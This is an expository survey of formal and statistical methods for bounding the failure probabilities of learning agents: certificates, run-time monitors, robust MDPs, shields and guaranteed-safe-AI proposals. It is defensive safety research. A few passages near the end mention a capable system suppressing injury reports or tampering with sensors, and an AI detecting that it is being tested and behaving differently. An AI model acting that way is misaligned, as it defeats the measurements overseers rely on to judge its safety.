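Suppose a loop subtracts 1 from x, then 2, then 3 and so on, until x is negative. The function x falls by at least 1 in each round, but it ends below zero, so it isn't a valid ranking function. The function max(x + 1, 0) is valid but not linear, so a search among linear functions can't find it. Allowing negative values would help, but rare and ever larger drops can then make a probabilistic proof invalid, as with termination proofs.

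In *Weakly Non-Negative Supermartingales for Omega-Regular Verification*, Takisaka, Qing and Zhang (2026) prove that polynomial certificates can safely take negative values in a controlled way if the program draws its random numbers from fixed distributions with a bounded range. For such programs, increasingly rare drops can keep contributing to the function's average only if its expected value grows without limit, but the expected value is required not to rise. On 170 synthetic programs, the relaxed method raised the share of successful proofs by 20.0 to 23.5 percentage points.

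A neural network is a more flexible kind of template. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* describes a loop with two components:

1. A learner trains a network on sample states, with a penalty wherever the network violates a condition of the certificate.
2. A verifier searches the whole state space for a violation, using a solver for logical formulas about real numbers.
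3. If the verifier finds a violation, the learner adds that state to its samples and trains again.

The proof depends only on the verifier's final check, so the neural learner need not be reliable. But the verifier needs a full model of the system, and the solver scales poorly to large ones. A variant by Rickard and colleagues avoids the solver and derives a statistical guarantee from the training samples themselves. The same kind of loop can train a policy along with its certificate.

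### Value functions as certificates

Reinforcement learning often produces a *value function* V(s), the expected discounted reward from each state s under a policy. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro et al., 2026) shows that, with the right rewards, this function contains a certificate for the policy.

For a Streett pair (A, B), let U contain B and all states from which the process almost surely never visits A or B. The agent earns 1 for each step in U and nothing elsewhere. With a discount factor γ, its total reward is at most C = 1/(1 − γ). Then C − V is a Streett supermartingale if

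- the process starts in a region I and almost surely never leaves it;
- from every state in I, the process almost surely reaches U;
- a single number H limits the expected time to reach U from all states of I that are in A but not in B.

The agent earns no reward outside U, so each step there brings future rewards closer and removes one factor of γ from their discount. V therefore rises on average, and C − V falls. From states in A but not in B, the average decrease in C − V is at least (1 − γ)γ^(H − 1).

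In one example, a controller halves a number x at each step, while noise adds or subtracts up to 0.1. Starting from 100, x must settle between −1 and 1 without first dropping below −1. It gets there in seven steps. With γ = 0.99, C is 100 and V starts at 100 × 0.99^7 = 93.2, so C − V starts at 6.8. This difference falls to 5.9 after one step and reaches 0 when x settles.

Defining these rewards requires knowing which states the policy will never leave, which is usually unrealistic. A second design needs only the specification. It rewards visits to B, penalizes visits to A outside B, and applies the discount only in those states. The constant C is then the reward for a visit to B divided by 1 − γ. This design requires a limit H on the expected number of visits to A before B, from every state in I. The reward must also be large enough compared with the penalty, at least 8.4 times as large when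 H = 7 and γ = 0.99.

An engineer doesn't have to verify the assumptions about H, because C − V is a valid certificate if it passes a direct check of the Streett conditions, regardless of how it was obtained.

Abate and colleagues tested eight specifications on a 20 × 20 grid where each move went in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and sideways otherwise. For each specification, they used one policy that satisfied it almost surely and one that did not. Under both reward designs, the certificate was valid for every satisfying policy and invalid for the others. The model checker PRISM confirmed the results. One of the rejected policies succeeded with probability 0.83, but certificates of this kind provide no information about such a policy unless combined with a stochastic invariant.

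These tests computed V exactly from a known model. A value function learned from experience contains errors, and using a neural network to represent it adds more. Abate and colleagues leave open how such errors affect the certificate and how to correct them.

### Checking a certificate at run time

A certificate proves something about a model, and the deployed system may behave differently. Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, built a monitor that watches a single run for evidence that a certificate no longer holds. A rise in the certificate's value proves nothing by itself, since the value only has to behave well on average. The monitor therefore collects evidence by betting against the certificate:

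1. It starts with a wealth of 1.
2. Before each step, it stakes a fraction λ of its wealth.
3. After the step, it computes a score, which is positive if the certificate's value changed by more than its allowed average. The monitor scales the score so that it is never below −1.
4. It multiplies its wealth by 1 + λ × score.

If the certificate holds, the average score is at most zero, so no betting strategy can increase the monitor's wealth on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, so a monitor that raises an alarm at 20 has at most a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, even if it runs forever.

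For example, a robot moves 0.01 units toward its target with probability 3/4 and slips back the same distance with probability 1/4. Its distance from the target is a ranking supermartingale that falls by 0.005 per step on average. A slip scores 3/4 and a step forward scores −1/4. If the monitor always stakes half its wealth, a slip multiplies that wealth by 1.375 and a step forward multiplies it by 0.875, and these factors average 1. If the robot comes to a slope where it slips half the time, the monitor's wealth typically grows by about 10 percent per step and reaches 20 after about 33 steps.

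This alarm would be correct, because the distance no longer falls on average. But the robot would still reach its target almost surely, as a symmetric random walk does. An alarm is evidence against the certificate, and the requirement may still hold for another reason. The method still gives engineers some warning about liveness requirements, which no finite observation can refute.

Giacobbe and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the stake. When the certificate fails only in some places, giving more weight to scores from nearby states helps. Across 18 settings of three control systems, this strategy raised an alarm in 84 percent of runs, compared with 30 percent for a strategy that weighted all past scores equally. On 16 learned controllers with neural certificates under changed conditions, the alarm rates were 43 and 11 percent.

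Small violations are hard to detect even if they are constant. When a controller lost 5 percent of its control input, the certificate's condition failed at every step, but each monitor detected the failure in fewer than half of 50 runs. With a 20 percent loss, every monitor detected it in all 50. The researchers' general bound on detection time grows with the inverse square of the average score. If scores never exceed 1, a monitor with a suitable fixed stake has at least a 95 percent chance of raising an alarm within about 4,800 steps if the average score is 0.1, and within about 480,000 steps if it is 0.01.

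## What does a guarantee mean when the probabilities are uncertain or learned?

Certificates assume a known model, but its transition probabilities are usually estimated from data. A small error in these probabilities often changes the result only slightly. Over unlimited time, however, changing a transition probability from zero to a tiny positive number can raise the probability of eventual failure from 0 to 1.

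Suppose an agent repeats the same operation forever, and each repetition fails with probability p. The agent stays safe forever with probability 1 if p is zero, but that probability drops to 0 for any positive p, even one in a trillion. Testing can't tell a p of zero from a p of one in a trillion, because a million repetitions without a failure are certain in the first case and 99.9999 percent likely in the second.

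The same jump affects liveness. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of tossing a coin until it lands heads. This succeeds with probability 1 if heads is possible and 0 otherwise, but no finite series of tails proves that heads is impossible. In general, finite data can therefore support a guarantee over unlimited time only with assumptions like those that help learners: a list of the possible transitions (the "grey box" setting) or a lower bound p_min on their probabilities (the "black box" setting).

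A deadline removes the jump, because the probability of failing within n steps is at most np. The jump also disappears if the agent can leave the loop. In the running example, the agent finishes with probability 0.09 at each step. If it crashes with probability c per step, it eventually crashes with probability c/(c + 0.09), which falls smoothly to zero as c does.

### Planning for the worst probabilities

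An *interval MDP* gives each transition a range of possible probabilities. A *robust MDP* is more general and allows any set of possible transition probabilities. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes a robust MDP as a game in which the agent picks an action and an adversary then picks the probabilities from the set.

Let U(s, a) be the set of distributions over the next state that are possible after action a in state s. The lowest crash probability x(s) that the agent can guarantee from s satisfies the worst-case Bellman equation

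x(s) = min over actions a of [ max over P in U(s, a) of Σ P(s′) x(s′) ],

where the sum runs over all next states s′, and x is 1 for *crashed* and 0 for *finished*. The correct x is the least nonnegative solution. With intervals, the inner maximum is easy to find. One first gives every next state its minimum probability, then hands out the rest to the most dangerous states, up to their limits.

Suppose the running example's crash probability c is known only to lie between 0.005 and 0.02. The chance of finishing stays at 0.09, so the chance of continuing to work is 0.91 − c. The equation for *working* is

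x = max over c of [ c + (0.91 − c)x ].

The maximum is at c = 0.02, which gives x = 0.02/0.11, or about 0.18. At c = 0.005, x is about 0.05. The interval is therefore too wide to determine whether the agent meets the requirement of crashing with probability at most 0.1. The result also depends on which other probability changes with c. If the probability of continuing to work stays at 0.90 and a higher c lowers the probability of finishing, x ranges from 0.05 to 0.20.

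The solution x is also a supermartingale certificate, whatever probabilities the adversary picks from the interval. The bound of 0.18 therefore holds even if the crash probability changes at every step, as long as it stays between 0.005 and 0.02.

### Independence across states

The equation assumes *rectangularity*, which means that the adversary can pick the probabilities for each state and action separately. This can make a bound too pessimistic. Suppose a drone must make two crossings. The first fails with probability w and the second with probability 0.1 − w, where w depends on the wind direction and lies between 0 and 0.1. For any wind direction, the drone fails with probability at most 0.1. A rectangular model lets the adversary choose w separately for each crossing, so both can fail with probability 0.1, and the bound is 1 − 0.9², or 0.19.

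A weaker version requires independence between states but lets the actions in one state share their uncertainty. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024) explains that the adversary must then pick the probabilities before seeing the agent's action. This gives less pessimistic bounds but makes the computation harder, and without any independence the problem is NP-hard.

### From counts to intervals

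If an agent has tried an action N times in a state, the share of tries that led to a given next state estimates that transition's probability. Hoeffding's inequality limits the error. With probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate is within

√( ln(2/γ) / (2N) )

of the true value. If a model has m unknown transitions and all the intervals must be correct together with probability 1 − δ, one can set γ = δ/m, dividing δ evenly like a lifetime risk budget. This split is cheap because γ appears only inside a logarithm. Going from 3 transitions to 100,000 makes each interval about 1.8 times as wide at δ = 0.05.

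Suppose engineers observe 10,000 steps from *working*, with 100 crashes and 900 finishes. For δ = 0.05 and three transitions, the error bound on each estimated probability is 0.0155. The crash probability per step is then at most 0.0255 and the finish probability at least 0.0745, so the worst-case probability of ever crashing is about 0.25, compared with 0.1 from the observed frequencies.

Hoeffding's inequality gives loose bounds for rare events because its error margin is the same for every probability. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the exact distribution of the count. With the same data, it puts the crash probability between about 0.008 and 0.013, which lowers the overall bound to about 0.13. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) found in *What Are the Odds?* that better intervals can reduce the number of samples needed by up to two orders of magnitude.

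### Confidence and probability

The result is a two-level statement: *with confidence 1 − δ over the data, the agent fails with probability at most p*. Here p accounts for chance events while the agent runs, and δ accounts for the possibility that the data were misleading, in which case the bound p may be wrong by any amount. The two are not interchangeable, since more data can reduce δ without making the agent any safer.

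Suppose a company collects data and deploys the agent only if the analysis proves the bound. The agent can then fail only if the data are misleading, which has probability at most δ, or if it has bad luck under a correct bound, which has probability at most p. Before any data come in, the probability that this procedure ends in failure is therefore at most δ + p. With δ = 0.05 and p = 0.000001, this limit is just over 5 percent, almost all of it from δ.

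### What a rare-event bound costs

The simplest test runs the agent n times and counts failures. If the true failure probability is p or more, n independent runs all succeed with probability at most (1 − p)^n. To show with 95 percent confidence that failure is less likely than p, one needs

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), or about 3/p,

runs without a failure. For one in a million, this is about three million runs. If one of them fails, the required total rises to about 4.7 million. Hoeffding's inequality would require 1.5 trillion.

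If each run takes an hour, three million runs take 342 years, or about four months with 1,000 copies running in parallel. Reducing the total δ + p to one in a million, split equally between δ and p, would require about 29 million runs.

A record without failures can support a low-risk guarantee only over a much shorter future period. Suppose an agent has a constant probability of failure per step and has worked for n steps without failing. At 95 percent confidence, that probability could still be as high as about 3/n, which would give the agent about a 95 percent chance of failing within the next n steps. Showing with the same confidence that the risk over a working life of m steps is below 1 percent requires about 298m steps without failure.

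A model can make it possible to establish such bounds with far fewer tests. Suppose a disaster requires two safeguards to fail, and each fails independently with probability below one in 1,000. Showing that both probabilities are this low takes about 3,700 failure-free tests of each safeguard, and multiplying the two bounds gives one in a million. This takes 7,400 tests instead of three million, but the result now depends on the assumption that the failures are independent.

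### Statistical model checking

Statistical model checking applies these ideas to a whole MDP. It samples runs, builds intervals, solves the resulting interval MDP, and repeats until the upper and lower bounds are close. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) presented the first practical version for reaching a goal with no time limit. On a model with 272 states, the older method by Brázdil and colleagues would have needed about 10^338 steps before its first update.

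The table shows the gap between the bounds after at most 30 minutes. A gap of 1 means that the algorithm has learned nothing.

| Model | States | Gap if the number of next states is known | Gap if only p_min is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus protocol | 272 | 0.009 | 0.171 |
| Pacman | 498 | 0.0006 | 0.009 |
| Dining philosophers | 956 | about 0 | 1 |
| Wireless network | 2,954 | about 0 | 0.867 |
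| FireWire | 83,153 | 0.006 | 1 |

When the number of next states is known, the algorithm can stop looking for new transitions once it has seen them all. Otherwise it must try each action often enough to rule out a transition of probability p_min. In this harder setting, the gap fell below 0.1 on only 6 of 16 benchmarks.

A 95 percent interval is valid for a number of samples fixed in advance. An engineer who recalculates it after every batch until the answer is precise enough has many chances to get a wrong interval and may stop on one. Kueffner and colleagues prove that, with standard intervals, this can make it certain that an interval will eventually be wrong. They found that most earlier methods for unlimited time reuse the full confidence level in every round, which invalidates their correctness proofs. Ashok and colleagues avoid this flaw by dividing the total allowed error probability,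 δ, across the rounds, with half in the first, a quarter in the second, and so on.

Kueffner and colleagues use *confidence sequences*, which are intervals that are all correct at once with probability 1 − δ, however long the sampling lasts. One construction bets against each candidate value q of a transition probability, much as the run-time monitor bets against a certificate. It starts with a wealth of 1 and rejects q once the wealth exceeds 1/δ, which happens to the true value with probability at most δ. The interval consists of the values not yet rejected. The new tool needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best tool.

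Stopping rules matter for the simple failure count too. If a team resets the count after each failure and waits for three million clean runs in a row, it will almost surely get them eventually at any failure rate below 1, so the streak alone does not show that the failure rate is low. Restarting makes sense only if the team has changed the agent, and even then the new series needs its own share of δ.

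### Learning a policy that can stop at any time

Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, combine learning with planning. Their method assumes that the possible transitions are known and repeats three steps:

1. It computes the best policy for the worst probabilities in the current intervals, along with the performance that this policy guarantees if the intervals are correct.
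2. If the guarantee is too weak, it collects more runs, favoring actions that would be best if the uncertain probabilities turned out well.
3. It updates the intervals and starts again.

*Linearly updating intervals* are an alternative to Hoeffding intervals. Each has a strength, the number of past observations it counts for, and new data shift its endpoints as in a weighted average. These intervals usually narrow faster than Hoeffding intervals, but they are not guaranteed to contain the true value.

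The methods so far assume one fixed environment, but a drone may face different winds every day. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, treat each day's conditions as a random draw from an unknown distribution. They train a policy on one set of sampled environments and test it on another. In each test environment, they learn an interval MDP and compute a lower bound on the policy's chance of success.

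With 300 test environments for the drone, the lowest of these bounds was 0.710, while the policy's true success rate in the worst test environment was 0.711. With 99 percent confidence, at most 2.7 percent of new environments give the drone less than a 0.710 chance of completing its task. In a random new environment, it therefore succeeds with probability at least 0.973 × 0.710, or about 0.69. If the success rates were known exactly, the failure-free rule would lower the 2.7 percent to 1.5 percent. Users can also ignore the five worst test environments. This may raise the guaranteed success rate, but up to 5.2 percent of new environments could then fall below it.

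### Shields that block risky actions

A *shield* is a program that checks each action an agent chooses and replaces any that is too dangerous. This lets the agent learn freely within safe limits. The first shields excluded every risk. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced shields that tolerate some risk and compute it from a known model.

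A common kind of shield blocks an action if it is much riskier than the safest one available. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that this doesn't bound the total risk, because an agent can take one tolerated risk after another. They also prove that no shield can both guarantee a probability bound and allow every safe policy. Suppose chance sends an agent left or right with probability 1/2 each. On either side, it can choose a harmless action or a fatal one, and the limit on the probability of death is 0.5. A policy that picks the fatal action only on the left is safe, and so is one that picks it only on the right. A shield that allows both policies must also allow one that picks the fatal action on both sides, which always kills the agent.

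A shield has information only about the current run. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) gets around this limitation by making the agent commit in advance to how it divides the risk. The agent starts with a budget equal to the permitted failure probability. Before each random step, it assigns a new budget to every possible next state, and the average of these budgets may not exceed the current one. In the example, the agent can assign 1 to the left and 0 to the right, or the reverse, but not 1 to both.

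This method also works with learned intervals if the average uses the worst-case probabilities in those intervals. If the chance of going left is only known to be between 0.4 and 0.6, a budget of 1 on the left could add 0.6 to the average, which is too much. The agent may assign the left a budget of at most 0.83 and take the fatal action there with that probability.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared their robust shields with ones that treat the observed frequencies as exact. They used variants of a media streaming task, a grid world and Pacman, with 10 to 20,000 samples per action in each state and 95 percent confidence. The frequency-based shields often missed the required safety level when data were scarce. The robust shields met it, with lower rewards at first, and approached the performance of a shield that uses the true model as the data grew. Each evaluation had only 15 episodes,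 and 15 safe episodes in a row are compatible with an 18 percent failure rate, so the evidence for the bound comes more from the proof than from the tests.

These shields need data before the agent starts learning. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) instead updates the shield during training. This shield allows an action if, according to the learned model, the agent can then stay safe for the next 100 steps with probability at least 0.95. If no action qualifies, it allows the safest action and any that are nearly as safe.

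In a task where an agent collects rewards near a gravity well, 99.2 percent of episodes were unsafe without a shield. The learned shield reduced this to about 4 percent, similar to the 4.5 percent for a shield that knew the true probabilities. It also reduced the average reward from 30.4 to 8.3. In an aircraft task, the learned shield did slightly worse than no shield, with 8.3 percent of episodes unsafe instead of 7.3 percent. The shield had too little data about other routes, so it kept the aircraft on a familiar one that was not the safest.

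A shield's effectiveness can also depend on how far it looks ahead. In a task where the agent picks one of two roads and follows it for 100 steps, a shield that looked 75 steps ahead left the failure rate at 40.1 percent, the same as without a shield. Looking 100 steps ahead reduced it to zero. The adaptive shield doesn't guarantee safety during training either, because the agent sometimes tries random actions that the shield would block.

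### If the probabilities change

A bound from the worst-case equation still holds if the probabilities change but stay within their intervals. However, the intervals may stop containing the true probabilities after a change, because Hoeffding's inequality assumes that all samples come from one fixed distribution. Suppose the running example's crash probability rises from 0.01 to 0.05 after 10,000 steps. After 1,000 more steps, the agent has crashed about 150 times in 11,000, and the Hoeffding interval runs from 0 to 0.028, which excludes the current value of 0.05.

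Linearly updating intervals react faster if their strength, the number of observations they count for, is low. Suppose an interval from 0.005 to 0.02 has a strength of 100 to 200 observations. After 1,000 new steps with 50 crashes, Suilen and colleagues' rule moves it to between 0.046 and 0.047, which is much closer to the true value of 0.05 but still excludes it. Engineers who expect the probability to change must therefore choose between a guarantee that assumes limits on the change and an estimate that follows the change without a guarantee. A run-time monitor can also warn them of a change, though often only after many steps.

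### If the state leaves something out

If an MDP's state omits something that affects what happens next, the overall bound can be wrong even when the interval for each transition is correct. Suppose the two safeguards both fail whenever the power fails, and only then, and that the power fails once in 2,000 times. Each safeguard does fail less often than once in 1,000 times, but they always fail together, so the probability of disaster is one in 2,000 instead of one in a million.

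Adding the power supply to the state would fix this model, but only if the modeller thinks to include it. Schnitzer and colleagues' method covers hidden conditions that stay the same throughout a run, such as the wind, without having to measure them. Testing whole runs avoids the problem entirely, because the failure-free rule requires only that the runs be independent and resemble later use, whatever happens inside them. However, this takes three million runs, and the result covers only runs of the length tested.

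Some methods avoid estimating probabilities by assuming exact knowledge of the system's dynamics. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) reports 100 percent safety on tasks that include flying a simulated quadrotor with a ten-dimensional state. The proof requires known, deterministic dynamics, so it does not cover an unmodeled gust of wind.

### If deployment differs from the data

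All these guarantees assume that the data come from the conditions the agent will later face. If the conditions differ, a bound can sometimes be adjusted. When no event's probability differs by more than η between testing and deployment, a failure bound of p becomes p + η. Even an η of one in 1,000 raises a bound of one in a million to just over one in 1,000, which is about 1,000 times weaker.

A limit on the ratio is more useful for rare events. If every situation is at most k times as likely in deployment as in testing, failure is at most k times as likely too. With k = 10, a failure probability of one in a million rises to at most one in 100,000. For the drone, the share of environments in which it may fall below its guaranteed success rate could rise from 2.7 to 27 percent.

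Engineers can't get η or k from the test data, so they need either knowledge of the new conditions or samples from them, and rare conditions again require many samples. If deployment includes a situation that never occurs in testing, no finite k exists. The agent's failure probability in that situation could be 1, so engineers can bound the risk it adds only by bounding how often it arises.

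## Is a bounded failure probability adequate against catastrophic AI failures?

Even a correct bound may permit too much risk. A 1 percent chance of failure may be acceptable for a robot that delivers parcels, but not for a system whose failure could kill millions of people.

The main argument for bounds is that absolute safety is unattainable, because nobody can rule out every failure of a machine that deals with people, weather and worn parts. A bound expresses the remaining risk as a number that outsiders can check and dispute. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) cites bridges as a precedent. About 25 percent of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later reduced the rate to under 0.4 percent per decade.

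### Targets in aviation and nuclear power

Certification guidance for large airliners in Europe and the United States sets a lower limit for more severe failures:

| Effect of the failure | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion |

The last figure comes from dividing a risk budget. Serious accidents once happened about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators therefore allowed one serious accident caused by aircraft systems per 10 million flight hours. They made the admittedly arbitrary assumption that an airliner's systems can fail catastrophically in about 100 ways, and gave each an equal share of the budget. A separate rule forbids any design in which a single failure causes a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

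Aviation is only a partial precedent for AI, because these rates apply to equipment that breaks or wears out. DO-178C, the industry standard for aviation software, requires stricter development and testing when an error would have worse effects, but it does not require a failure rate.

In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set the goal that reactor accidents should raise a neighbor's risk of accidental death by at most 0.1 percent. In practice, it uses targets that are easier to calculate, such as core damage at most once in 10,000 reactor-years.

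The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Five cores have melted in that time, counting only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three reactors at Fukushima, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. Designs and sites differ, so this rate doesn't refute the calculation for any particular plant. But the three Fukushima meltdowns followed the same earthquake and tsunami, and a calculation that treats reactors separately would miss such a shared cause.

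### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want comparable guarantees for AI. They call a system *guaranteed safe* if three components together produce a quantitative guarantee:

- A *world model* describes how the system's outputs affect the world. It can treat human behavior as an adversary's choices, as in an MDP, so that the guarantee holds whatever people do within stated limits.
- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, for example with a PCTL formula.
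- A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not.

"Safety" here has a broader meaning than in Alpern and Schneider's definition and covers the most important requirements of any kind.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10. Standardized tests are at level 2, and only levels 8 to 10 give strong guarantees. A level 8 verifier can report after a finite time how much of the system's behavior it has not yet covered. A level 9 verifier proves an upper bound on the probability of failure, and at level 10 the proof is also short enough for people to read.

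### Bounding harm when the true model is unknown

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) derives a bound on the probability of harm that allows for the world model being wrong. The oracle starts with a countable list of theories about the world, one of which is true. Each theory assigns a probability to every sequence of observations and to harm from every action. The oracle gives each theory a prior probability, updates it by Bayes' rule as data arrive, and blocks an action if the bound on its probability of harm is too high.

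The bound follows from Ville's inequality, which also underlies supermartingale certificates. Let π be the prior probability of the true theory and w its current probability.

1. By Bayes' rule, 1/w is a weighted sum with one term for each theory. Each term contains the probability that the theory gave the data, divided by the probability that the true theory gave them.
2. The true theory generates the next observation z. On average, the factor P(z under another theory)/P(z under the true theory) is at most 1, because the denominator cancels the probability of z. So 1/w never rises on average.
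3. Since 1/w starts at 1/π, it reaches 1/(δπ) with probability at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, w therefore never falls below δπ.
4. The oracle ranks the theories by current probability. It keeps each theory whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those above it. The combined probability is at most 1, so if α is below δπ, the oracle keeps the true theory.
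5. The highest probability of harm under any kept theory is then at least the true probability of harm.

With probability at least 1 − δ, this bound holds for every action at every time, even if the data come from a changing process.

For example, suppose 1,000 theories were equally likely at first and the data have ruled out all but three. With δ = 0.01, α must be below 0.00001.

| Theory | Current probability | Probability that the action causes harm |
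|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.00001 |
| B | 0.0999 | 0.0001 |
| C | 0.0001 | 0.5 |

Averaging over the theories gives a probability of harm of about 0.00007. But the oracle must keep theory C, so its bound is 0.5 and it blocks the action. That caution is needed only if C is true. The guarantee depends on the true theory being on the list, and the designers must choose α without knowing that theory's prior probability.

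If the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, a simpler rule works. The oracle uses the theory with the highest product of current probability and predicted harm, which here is also C. After enough data, the selected theory's estimate is at least the true probability of harm, but the general theorem does not specify how much data is enough.

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on an agent that chose among ten gambling machines for up to 25 rounds. A machine exploded if it paid out too much. The oracle blocked almost every action when α was near 0, and explosions were frequent when α was near 1. At values in between, the oracle performed much like simple averaging. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when the permitted risk was 10 percent per action, because 25 actions at that risk have a 93 percent chance of causing at least one explosion.

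### Where these programs stand

Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, founded in 2025, is developing a "Scientist AI" that would estimate the probability of harm and block risky actions by other AI systems. In July 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, gave a bound on a different risk, that training produces a predictor which would itself cause harm:

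P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

The definition of R groups possible predictors by how well they meet the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply a group's share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the bound would be one in a billion.

The inequality is proved, but the claim that C and R are small rests on informal arguments. R should be small because a dangerous predictor must underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, which is unlikely by chance. C should be small because training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers. The result doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or several predictors interacting. It also measures harm by the probabilities an ideal reasoner would infer from the training data, so it doesn't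 protect against hazards that the data don't reveal.

In September, LawZero (2026) announced a commitment of up to 300 million Canadian dollars from Canada and Germany. It plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a related program, Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple launched. It originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that rapid progress in general AI had made building verification tools more useful than building specialized AI systems. By May 2026, as Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI*, the program had moved £18 million to these tools and concluded that timely international agreement on gatekeepers was less likely.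 Its applications now focus first on cybersecurity, and it ends in late 2027. Neither program yet has a working system that bounds the risk of catastrophe from general-purpose AI.

### Harm outside the model

A proof about a model doesn't necessarily apply to the world. *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (Dickson, 2024) illustrates this with NASA's Perseverance rover. Engineers verified that certain internal errors would not make the landing software fail, but they proved nothing about the landing. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about 20 percent of the risk. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 percent.

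Dickson argues that the most serious AI threats are too complex to model. To prove that an arbitrary DNA sequence is harmless, one might have to simulate years of its effects on a human body, which has 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

A commenter on Dickson's post replies that the actual proposals are narrower. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, for instance, DNA synthesizers that provably can't make certain known pathogens, which requires no model of the human body. They also argue that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes those assumptions explicit. If a model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps in the model stays safe in the world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n.

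This reply works only if someone can justify a small ε. *Probing the Improbable*, by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, shows that the chance of a flaw in an argument can outweigh the tiny risk it estimates. Suppose a proof limits the risk of disaster to one in a billion. If the proof has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster is one in 100 if it is, the flaw contributes a risk of one in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the proved bound, and proving a tighter bound within the same model would hardly reduce it.

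Harm is also hard to define. A designer may use a measurable substitute, such as the number of reported injuries, but a capable system could lower that number by preventing reports. Bengio and colleagues' oracle can consider several interpretations of harm at once, but the theories "harm occurred" and "the sensors recorded harm" predict the same data while the sensors work, so such data cannot show which theory is right. The cautious rule helps by keeping both theories, provided that α is low enough and tampering with the sensors also counts as harm under the right theory.

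### Rates too low to test

Testing must run for about three billion hours, or 342,000 years, without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that catastrophic failures occur less than once per billion hours. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods can't establish such rates. Models that extrapolate from the decline in failures as programmers fix bugs still require too much testing.

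Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 with Bayesian methods. Suppose engineers initially treat all constant failure rates as equally likely and then observe t hours without a failure. The probability that the system survives another s hours is

t/(t + s).

A system that has run without failure throughout testing has only a 1/2 chance of surviving as long again. After 10,000 hours of successful tests, its chance of surviving a billion hours is about one in 100,000. Much greater confidence would have to come from something other than the tests.

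Running many copies of a program in parallel would speed up the tests, but engineers can't deliberately expose the public to a possible catastrophe. They would have to use simulations, which again depend on a model. Dalrymple and colleagues add that an AI system might detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Any substantial change to the system would also require new tests.

Testing is more useful for less demanding reliability targets. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Where they can, engineers who only follow a standard that doesn't require a reliability figure may miss opportunities to reduce risk.

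### Equal probabilities, unequal disasters

A limit on the probability of failure does not depend on how many people a failure would kill. Compare three systems, each with only one way to fail:

| System | Chance of failure per year | Deaths if it fails | Expected deaths per year | Average deaths in the worst one-in-a-million share of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 10 |
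| B | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 100 |
| C | 1 in 100 million | 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 10,000 |

C is the safest of the three by a probability bound, but all three have the same expected deaths. The last column is a tail measure, an average over only the worst outcomes, and by that measure C is the most dangerous. This ranking depends on how much of the tail is included. If the measure covered the worst one in 10,000 outcomes instead, B and C would tie at 100 deaths.

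Another approach is to set a separate limit for each level of severity, as aviation does. Dalrymple and colleagues propose using a *societal risk curve*, which gives the highest acceptable frequency for accidents of each size. A Dutch guideline for hazardous industrial sites reduces the permitted frequency a hundredfold for each tenfold increase in deaths. If system A only just met this guideline, B could fail at most once in 100,000 years and C at most once in 10 trillion years.

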